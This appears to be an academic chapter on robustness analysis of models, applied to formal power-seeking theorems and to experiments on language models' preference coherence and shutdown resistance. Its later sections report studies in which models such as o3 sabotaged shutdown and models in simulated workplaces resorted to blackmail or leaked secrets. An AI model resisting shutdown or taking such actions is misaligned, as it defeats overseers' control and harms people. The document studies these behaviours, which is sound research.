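The ecologist Richard Levins wanted to understand populations whose full description might take a hundred simultaneous equations, with some parameters that would each take a lifetime to measure. Any usable model had to simplify, and it was often unclear whether a result came from the biology or from the simplification. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model.

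His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Three models supported this claim. One allowed only two kinds of environment, another allowed a continuous range, and the third added simple genetics.

Levins also described two models that agreed because they shared an unintended assumption. Both implied that species with a higher growth rate, r, have smaller average populations. One was the logistic equation, in which a population of size x grows at the rate rx(K − x)/K, where K is the number the environment can support. The other had many species of predators and prey, and no K. In both, a high r also made an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had intended. The result can reverse if outside predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time. A logistic population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If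 K is 100 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 50 animals when r is 0.2 and at 80 when r is 0.5.

### Looking for the shared structure

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out their argument. If at least one model in a group is true, whatever they all imply must be true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for what they imply. Idealized models are all false, so robustness analysis seems to fail in the cases it was meant for.

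Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, complained that Orzack and Sober had analysed finished models, whereas he had been describing how models are built. Weisberg, in his reply, accepts that their argument is valid for arbitrary groups of models, but he thinks theorists should then ask what structure the agreeing models share and whether that structure produces the result.

His example is a model of V prey and P predators:

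dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Averaged over time, there are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey. If r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the averages are 10 predators and 10 prey. A pesticide that lowers r by 0.2 and raises m by 0.2 changes these to 8 predators and 14 prey.

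The model also implies that both populations will rise and fall forever. This is no longer true if the environment can support only a limited number of prey, however large the limit, but the effect of the pesticide remains. With a limit of 50 prey, the same pesticide reduces the predators from 8 to about 5.8 and again raises the prey from 10 to 14.

Weisberg concludes that robustness analysis identifies a conditional claim but doesn't confirm it. The claim is that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the shared structure is present. Here the structure is that predator numbers depend mostly on how fast the prey grow, and prey numbers on how fast the predators die. To apply the claim to a real lake, an ecologist still has to show that the lake has this structure and that nothing else overrides it. Weisberg attributes confidence that such claims describe real populations to the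 earlier success of this kind of mathematics in ecology.

### The dispute in economics

Economists often replace one unrealistic assumption with another to see whether the result changes. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended this practice in 2010. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a model is about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. For example, some models imply that firms cluster together when transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and firms have strong market power. The result holds whether transport costs rise linearly with distance or a fraction of the goods is lost on the way (the "iceberg" assumption). Both assumptions are false, but the agreement suggests that the result depends on how high the costs are rather than on the exact formula.

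Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that robustness analysis can help discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. They argue partly that the models are rarely independent, because economists choose their assumptions from the same set. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that rival economists have an incentive to show that a result is fragile, so a field as a whole tests more assumptions than any one modeller would. But they concede that no amount of robustness analysis will help if everyone in a field builds on the same unquestioned core assumptions.

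*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) explains why models differ from measuring instruments. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the person's weight causes each reading. The state of the world doesn't cause a model's result in this way. Two models that share a core assumption may agree because of that assumption, whether or not it is true. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) adds that agreement between models supports a claim about the world only if there is reason to think the models are adequate, and not just by luck, for detecting whether the claim is true.

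### What models of AI agents share

The power-seeking models differ in many ways, but they treat goals similarly.

| Model | What it changes | What it still assumes about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The starting point: an optimal agent that collects rewards in a finite environment | Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Drops optimality | Every rearrangement of the agent's settings counts equally |
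| Krakovna and Kramar | Keeps only goals that fit the training record | Every rearrangement of the rewards for unfamiliar states counts equally |
| Tarsney | Drops summed rewards and most restrictions on the environment | Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function |

None of the four represents how training makes some goals more likely than others. Like most models of AI agents, they also tend to assume that the agent cares about outcomes rather than its own acts, that its goals stay fixed, and that it is a single thing separate from its environment.

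In Weisberg's terms, the models support a conditional claim, and support it well: if goals treat all outcomes alike, and staying on leaves more outcomes within reach, agents will tend to stay on. The models' agreement is not evidence that trained systems have goals of this kind, and the Dreamland example shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption. The agreement also doesn't extend to every form of power-seeking. Gallow, who also draws goals at random, finds a bias towards keeping choices open but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

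Weisberg suggests that if a varied enough group of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This is doubtful for AI. Theorists treat goals symmetrically because they don't know what goals AI systems will have, so their agreement reflects ignorance more than observation.

Agreement among models can add little support for a conclusion when the models share an assumption. Suppose five models all derive a conclusion from the same assumption, which has a probability of 0.3. If the assumption is true, so is the conclusion. If it is false, the models provide no evidence about the conclusion. Together they therefore show only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.3, as any one of them would alone. Any higher probability would have to come from reasons outside the models. If each model instead relied on a separate assumption with a probability of 0.3, and the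 five assumptions were independent, the probability that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the conclusion would be at least that probable.

Agreement does help when it is unclear whether the shared assumption is enough by itself to produce the result. Suppose a theorist has only one model and thinks there is a 50% chance that its result depends on some unrealistic detail. The guarantee is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If four more models with different details give the same result, she might lower her estimate of that chance to 5%, which raises the guarantee to 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Adding more models can't raise it above 0.3.

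To get past that ceiling, researchers need either evidence for the shared assumption or a model without it. Changing the mathematics is not enough if the assumption stays. In 2008 the philosophers Weisberg and Reisman also found the pesticide result in simulations that follow individual animals instead of whole populations. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that these simulations need different kinds of simplifications but represent the same core causes, so they test only the simplifications. For AI, a model without the shared assumption might derive shutdown resistance from how training selects behaviour, instead of drawing goals at random. That would be an example of Luo and Chua's second procedure, comparing different models.

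### Whether the assumptions can be relaxed separately

Robustness analysis assumes that a theorist can replace one part of a model and leave the rest alone. Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that this is often impossible, because scientists need the false assumptions to use the mathematics. For example, to derive the ideal gas law from the motion of molecules, physicists assume that the molecules don't interact and that their velocities are statistically independent. These assumptions let physicists describe the velocities with a bell curve. Rice contends that nobody can point to a part of the model that would remain accurate without them.

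He also argues that false assumptions often concern factors that matter. For example, geneticists use the Hardy–Weinberg model to predict how common each combination of two versions of a gene will be. If 60% of the copies in a population are of the first version, the model predicts that 36% of individuals will have two copies of it, 48% one of each, and 16% two of the second. The model assumes an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance, but chance affects evolution in every real population.

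Rice grants that some models may divide neatly into accurate and inaccurate parts. His own gas example does so to some extent, as van der Waals's correction of the ideal gas law shows. But his argument raises a real difficulty for the utility-maximizer model, because its assumptions of coherence, optimality and stable goals are connected.

A theorist can relax optimality and keep coherence, as with the softmax agents, which chose noisily among options that still had definite utilities. Relaxing coherence is harder because the theorist also has to redefine good choice. An agent that prefers staying on to asking a person, asking to shutting down, and shutting down to staying on has no best option among the three, so its choices can't be judged by how far they fall short of the best. For an agent with incomplete preferences, one could require only that it never choose an option when it prefers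 another that is available. That rule works when preferences are incomplete, but it rules out all three options for the agent with circular preferences.

The assumption that goals are stable is connected to both of the other assumptions. Tětek and colleagues' results imply that an agent that chooses slightly imperfectly, and can rewrite itself, might eventually lose its goals. And if a system picks tea over coffee in one conversation and coffee over tea in the next, someone who sees only those two choices can't tell whether its preferences are incoherent or are coherent but changed in between.

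A conclusion that holds when either of two assumptions is relaxed may not hold when both are. In the button example, preventing a press beat leaving the button alone by 3.2 units of utility. Suppose tampering with the button reduces the agent's utility by 2 units. Preventing a press is still better by 1.2, so an optimal agent resists. Suppose instead that tampering doesn't reduce utility, but the agent reliably rejects an option only when another beats it by more than 2 units. The advantage is 3.2, so the agent still resists. If both changes apply, the advantage of 1.2 is below the margin of 2, and the theorist can no longer predict what the agent will do.

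### Why partial checks may be enough

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other objection is that a result remains doubtful until someone has dealt with every false assumption behind it. Odenbaugh argues in *Robustness Redux* that the assumption replacing a false one is either true, in which case robustness analysis wasn't needed, or another idealization, in which case the result is still in doubt.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that nobody removes every false assumption, since the only model without any would be reality itself. By the same standard, a model of gravity whose gravitational constant was 0.3% too low wouldn't represent gravity at all. They think confidence should grow by degrees as modellers test more assumptions. The replacement assumption needn't be true, as long as the comparison shows that the result didn't depend on the original one.

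Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that deriving a result without some assumption shows that the assumption wasn't needed, which makes it more likely that the remaining ones are responsible for the result. Sober, Orzack and a colleague had objected in 2025 that a derivation is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and don't know in advance what their assumptions imply. He accepts that they learn about the link between the core assumptions and the result, not whether the core assumptions are true. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* likewise allows that a robust result can be false because all the models share a false component.

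This seems right, and it fits the calculation above. Turner and Tadepalli made progress by dropping the assumption of optimality, because there was good reason to suspect that the power-seeking theorems needed it. Partial checks are enough to support a conditional claim if someone also tests combinations of changes that might interact, but not to support a forecast about trained systems.

### Mistakes to look for

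A reviewer should first check whether the author has relaxed only harmless assumptions. Lehtinen points out that removing an assumption everyone already thought irrelevant adds almost nothing. In the example with four outcomes, adding softmax noise to a choice among all four could not change the average because the example is symmetric, so the test is less demanding than it looks. The distribution of goals was the assumption worth relaxing. A reviewer can compare the assumptions an author relaxed with those in the table of assumptions behind shutdown resistance.

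Another mistake is to answer every objection by saying that the conclusion holds "in the limit", for a sufficiently capable or coherent agent. Levins noted that modellers trained in physics tend to hope that small departures from realism will cause only small errors. Sometimes that is true, as it was for the agent that chose between shutdown and the best alternative with only a little noise. But the hotel robot stopped asking altogether when its user's error rate rose slightly. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) describes similar cases in physics, where a system's behaviour in the limit differs in kind from its behaviour as it approaches the limit. An author who appeals to the limit should therefore say how close a system must come for the conclusion to hold, and give some reason to expect real systems to come that close. Otherwise no observation of an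 existing system could count against the claim.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they reject a conclusion merely because one of its assumptions is false. Suppose an agent can't rank making tea against making coffee, but prefers either to being switched off. Its preferences are incomplete, so it isn't an expected-utility maximizer, yet it still has a reason to block the switch. A critic who points out that language models have incomplete preferences has to show that they lack the preference the argument needs, in this case between staying on and being off. The same applies to reassuring conclusions. The fact that people make mistakes isn't enough to dismiss the off-switch result, since a robot that is unsure enough will still defer to them.

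## Measuring how coherent trained models' preferences are

Researchers can also test the coherence assumption directly by asking language models to choose between outcomes and checking their answers against the axioms. The published results appear to conflict, but the studies often measure different things. In some, one utility function predicts more than 90% of a model's choices, while in others, a model's ranking of two options changes when their order is reversed. Some of the scores mean little unless compared with how an agent with no preferences would score on the same test.

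### Cycles and chance

In a typical test, the researcher describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, and tells the model to answer with a single letter. After enough questions, the researcher can count cycles, in which the model chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Even an agent that tosses a coin for each pair avoids cycles in most triples. Three options form three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. Random choice therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples on average, so a model that produces cycles in 15% is only modestly consistent.

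If a model does have a ranking, and each answer independently follows it with probability p, the cycle rate is p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9 and about 1% when p is 0.99. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged such answers. If the formula holds, GPT-4o followed a fixed ranking in about 95% of comparisons, Llama-4 in 86% and Gemini-2.5 in 81%.

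A model can avoid cycles without preferring anything. If the researcher numbers the outcomes and always lists the lower-numbered one as option "A", a model that always answers "A" will appear to rank them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Careful researchers therefore ask each question in both orders.

### How well a utility function fits

Another method is to fit a utility function to some of a model's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

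Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have means of 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

Across 23 language models, the fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

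These scores are high, but a high average doesn't show that a model has coherent preferences about the choices that matter most for an argument about AI. A model's choices could fit a utility function in nearly all easy cases, such as choosing between a kayak and an asteroid, even if the model had no settled preference between shutting down and staying on.

A good fit also doesn't show that the model computes utilities, just as the hospital administrator can act on a consistent price for a life without thinking of one. Mazeika and colleagues looked for internal evidence by training linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting an outcome's utility from the activity inside the network. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the network contains information about how it will rank outcomes, but a probe alone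 can't show that the network uses this information to choose. To test that, researchers would have to alter the information and see whether the choices changed.

### Changing the format of the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, varying only the layout, for example by listing the answers in reverse. The models' answers often shifted by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the models' apparent preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

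Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

This undermines the ranking of countries, but not the claim that GPT-4o has coherent preferences, since valuing all lives equally is coherent. It also leaves open whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. Researchers could find out by adding one life to one side, like the extra dollar added to the Fabergé egg. Forced choices can't reveal such gaps, because the model has to pick something. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with many gaps could look just as decisive if it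 had a fixed habit of choosing a certain way when it lacked a preference.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model has no strong preference, it often gives the same letter whichever way round the options appear, and they interpret this as its way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utility functions fit better across many models. They also found that, for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages and after changes in phrasing, punctuation and labels. This is compatible with much of what Khan and colleagues found, because a ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay largely the same while the model's choices between outcomes it values about equally change.

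The newest test of transitivity shows that averaging can hide information about a model's preferences. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, giving 21 pairs. Each model saw six sets of examples of different severity, each in two orders, for a total of 60 tests across the five models. The researchers calculated each model's choice probabilities from the first token of its answer.

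In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's more probable choices formed a ranking. Coin tosses would produce one only 0.24% of the time, because seven options have 5,040 possible rankings and there are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 questions. The 25% baseline applies only to triples. A stricter test required at least a 90% probability of following the ranking on every pair. The models passed it 8 times out of 60, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of those passes.

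Reversing the presentation order changed the model's ranking, or how its choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from Grok's worst violation to its second least bad. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all severities and orders, four of the five models had a complete ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the result of any of the model's 12 individual tests.

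A small example shows how averaging can create coherence. The numbers are the probabilities that a model chooses the first option in each pair.

| Pair | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Y over Z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| X over Z | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the original order, the model usually chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. But averaged over both orders, X ranks first, Y second and Z last.

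Averaging over orders makes sense if, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, order affects only near-ties. If order also changes the ranking, the average may describe preferences that the model never acts on. A deployed AI agent usually sees its options in one order and one wording, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing how it chooses under those conditions.

### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies that order and wording don't explain. They tested seven models with public parameters on four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They checked whether a model that usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z also chooses X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two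 choices. A model that followed a single ranking, with the same kind of noise on every item, would meet this condition. In nearly all cases, the models violated it by more than sampling error could explain, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

A model can break this condition without having cyclic preferences. For example, a model that chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 60% of the time, and X over Z 80% of the time still ranks X first, Y second and Z third. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues allows this pattern, because Z can have a noisier utility than X and Y. But it can't explain a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B would usually sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, an executive rather than an old woman, and an old woman rather than an athlete.

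Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several rankings and in effect draws one for each answer. Each ranking is coherent, but together they can produce cycles, like the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol on their company's board. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents.

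Chawla and colleagues think the rankings may come from the many people whose writing and feedback went into training. But OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 rankings for city populations, which are facts that don't depend on values. The model may have used several rules of thumb to guess, and some models could be doing the same on moral questions.

Wasson and colleagues also checked whether choices could come from a mixture of rankings, and only 13 of their 60 tests passed. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test. If the mixture account is right, though, modeling long projects as utility maximization becomes a problem. A plan to gather resources now and use them later makes sense only if the same ranking, or a similar one, still determines choices later.

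### Lotteries, budgets and beliefs

Expected-utility maximization requires consistent choices between lotteries as well as a ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities for lotteries with the probability-weighted averages of their utilities for the outcomes, and found that the gap was smaller in larger models.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models in the moral-choice test without reasoning, so their results may understate how coherent the same models are when they can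 reason first.

But reasoning did not make the preferences stable. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to simulate mild fear, the models refused every gamble. Separate utility functions could describe the choices before and after the prompt, but a theorist who assumes stable goals needs one function that covers both.

When a model violates expected utility theory, its choices may not show which axiom it violates. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that most people read the Allais choices as a violation of independence, but that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained them by giving up completeness instead. The difference matters for AI safety because some designs for agents that accept shutdown rely on incomplete preferences.

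No finite experiment can test continuity either, because, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. But researchers can check exactly whether a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximizing some utility function. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears, although 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only $8. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears, although Monday's basket would now have cost only $8. No utility function on which more fruit is better can explain both choices. On a standard index, a consistent shopper scores 1 and this shopper scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to 20%.

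Andrews reports that in a 2023 experiment GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this index, better than people in similar experiments. But the choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gave the model fewer opportunities to contradict itself. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which giving a model a professional role, such as economist, substantially reduced its consistency.

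Expected utility depends on coherent beliefs as well as coherent preferences. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone, which would be incoherent. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, while Mistral Large did 10% of the time. But when a probability should have moved steadily in one direction as some factor increased, each of the five models tested gave probabilities that reversed direction in 28% to 33% of cases. This second test depends partly on knowledge of causes, so it is less clearly a test of coherence. Still, even a model with a perfectly coherent ranking of outcomes would often choose the wrong means if its probabilities moved the wrong way.

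### From answers to conduct

A model whose stated preferences are fully coherent may still not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome was among those the model had ranked highest in one version of the prompt and lowest in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice.

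| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" writer or translator, instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the same models' utilities had predicted 94.4% of their stated choices. An agent that maximized those utilities, believed the promise and could easily improve its work would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked higher. The models may not have believed the promise, or training may have taught them to do equally good work whatever the reward. But they didn't ignore consequences altogether, since they did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The experiment is a good reason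 not to treat a fitted utility function as a goal that guides everything the model does.

Mazeika and colleagues found a closer connection in a simpler test. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over from multiple-choice questions to free answers, but the test covered single answers rather than courses of action.

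*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) looks at behavior more directly, measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal someone has given it. A model can fail at a task because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't apply the skill, so the paper tries to separate goal-directedness from ability. Suppose tests of the separate skills a task requires suggest that a model should succeed 90% of the time, but it succeeds at the full task only 60% of the time. The gap suggests that the model isn't fully pursuing the goal, although combining the skills may itself be difficult. The test doesn't measure whether the model has goals of its own, since a model could score perfectly by pursuing whatever each user asks, even if different users ask for opposite things.

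### Consistent errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, the consistent part of the error. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, the random part. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by average squared error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

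They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more random.

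Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of their errors that was random fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they may have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long series of steps reliably.

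This study and the one that found preferences become more coherent with scale measure different properties, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The diner with circular preferences about pizza toppings violates transitivity but could still give the same answers every time, while a model with a transitive ranking can give varying answers if it sometimes makes mistakes. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. (Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, ran the fellowship that produced the research.) In the discussion of the essay, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and said that they had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment.

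*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation between reasoning length and inconsistency still helps predict where a model will be inconsistent, but it is weaker evidence that long reasoning makes models lose track of their goals.

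Developers can also reduce random errors without changing the model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias contributes 0.04 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.16, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.02 and error-incoherence to 33%. An AI system that combines many attempts can therefore be much more consistent than the model it uses, although combining attempts is harder when each one has irreversible effects.

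A high share of random errors is also less reassuring if the developers trained the model towards the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: failure to meet the training objective, and differences between that objective and what the developers intended. They worry that the second part would dominate as models improve, because getting better at the wrong objective doesn't remove it. Their own tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the second part was very small there.

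## Comparing the model's predictions with what trained systems do

Coherent preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to resist shutdown. Researchers therefore also test for the predicted behaviours directly, by putting trained language models in situations where a utility maximizer would misbehave. The models often do misbehave, but the reason is harder to determine, because a system that has worked out that shutdown would defeat its goal can act just like one that has misread its instructions.

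### Resistance to shutdown

An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task, like the chess robot, should stop resisting once the task is done, while an agent that values staying on for its own sake should keep resisting.

In the 2025 experiment that Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran with maths problems, OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after a warning that it must comply. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the situation to find out why. A model collects problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. When it asks for the third problem, it learns that its next request will shut it down, so complying means never submitting anything. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro made that request anyway, in 1,000 attempts at each version.

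| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown comes before the answers are in, with no advance instruction about it | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the answers are in, with the original instructions | 100% |

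The researchers counted any action other than the instructed one as non-compliance, including saving its work or submitting early, so the first figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. With the clearer instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 attempts. No failures in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

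These results are evidence against a drive to survive, which should have appeared when the model had finished its work or when it faced being wiped. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions better explain the resistance.

But ambiguity and utility maximization aren't really rivals. Suppose an agent wants to do what its user wants and doesn't know which instruction matters more. Finishing the task is worth 10 if the user cares more about the maths, defying the shutdown costs 20 if the user cares more about that, and complying is worth 0. If the agent gives probability p to the second possibility, resisting is worth

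10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p,

so it resists when p is below 1/3. Clear instructions raise p to nearly 1, and the agent complies. It has maximized expected utility throughout.

Moving the shutdown to the end also can't show whether a model resists because it weighs consequences or because the wording confuses it, since the change removes both the agent's reason to resist and the conflict between its instructions. A better test would leave the wording unclear and vary how much work the shutdown destroys. If the task in the example were worth 100, the agent would resist whenever p was below 5/6. A model that weighs consequences should therefore resist more often when it could lose a hundred answers than when it could lose one, while a model that is merely confused about the wording need not.

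In the discussion of the experiment, one critic argues that clear instructions can outweigh a model's reasoning about which means are useful without removing it, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means. A defender of the post replies that the results show only the narrow instrumental reasoning that being shut down now would stop this task, and give no evidence that training has instilled a general tendency towards self-preservation. The critic answers that the worry was always about this narrow kind of reasoning.

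The critic is right that Bostrom's thesis needs only the narrow kind. A system that reasons this way about a list of maths problems could reason the same way about a larger project. But the experiment doesn't support the stronger forecast that a model will defy an order even when it understands that the order takes priority.

### Changing one factor at a time

The general method is to change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes in the way a given explanation predicts.

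| Possible explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has worked out that shutdown would defeat its goal | How much of the goal shutdown would defeat | Resistance rises and falls with the loss |
| It values staying on for its own sake | Let it finish the task first | It still resists |
| It is unsure which instruction takes priority | State the priority and leave the task alone | Resistance stops |
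| It has a habit of pushing past obstacles | Add an obstacle that makes no difference to the result | It gets round that one too |
| It is imitating stories about AI | Keep the incentives and change the story | Behaviour changes although nothing is at stake in the change |

More than one explanation can be right, and a change meant to affect one factor may affect another. For example, a new story can alter what the agent believes about its incentives.

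Imitation is a serious possibility because language models learn from human writing, which contains many characters who fight for their lives. This possibility matters for interpreting Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed models in simulated workplaces with considerable freedom to act and obstacles to their goals. According to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested were sometimes willing to do things such as blackmail someone or leak company secrets. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and knew of no cases in real use at the time.

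We would expect blackmail from a utility maximizer that doesn't mind harming people, but also from a text predictor continuing a story in which a cornered employee discovers a secret. We can't tell which explanation is right from the models' written reasoning, since characters in thrillers also explain their plans. A useful test would be to give a model the same secret and the same freedom without any threat to its goal. If it still resorted to blackmail, the goal wouldn't be the explanation.

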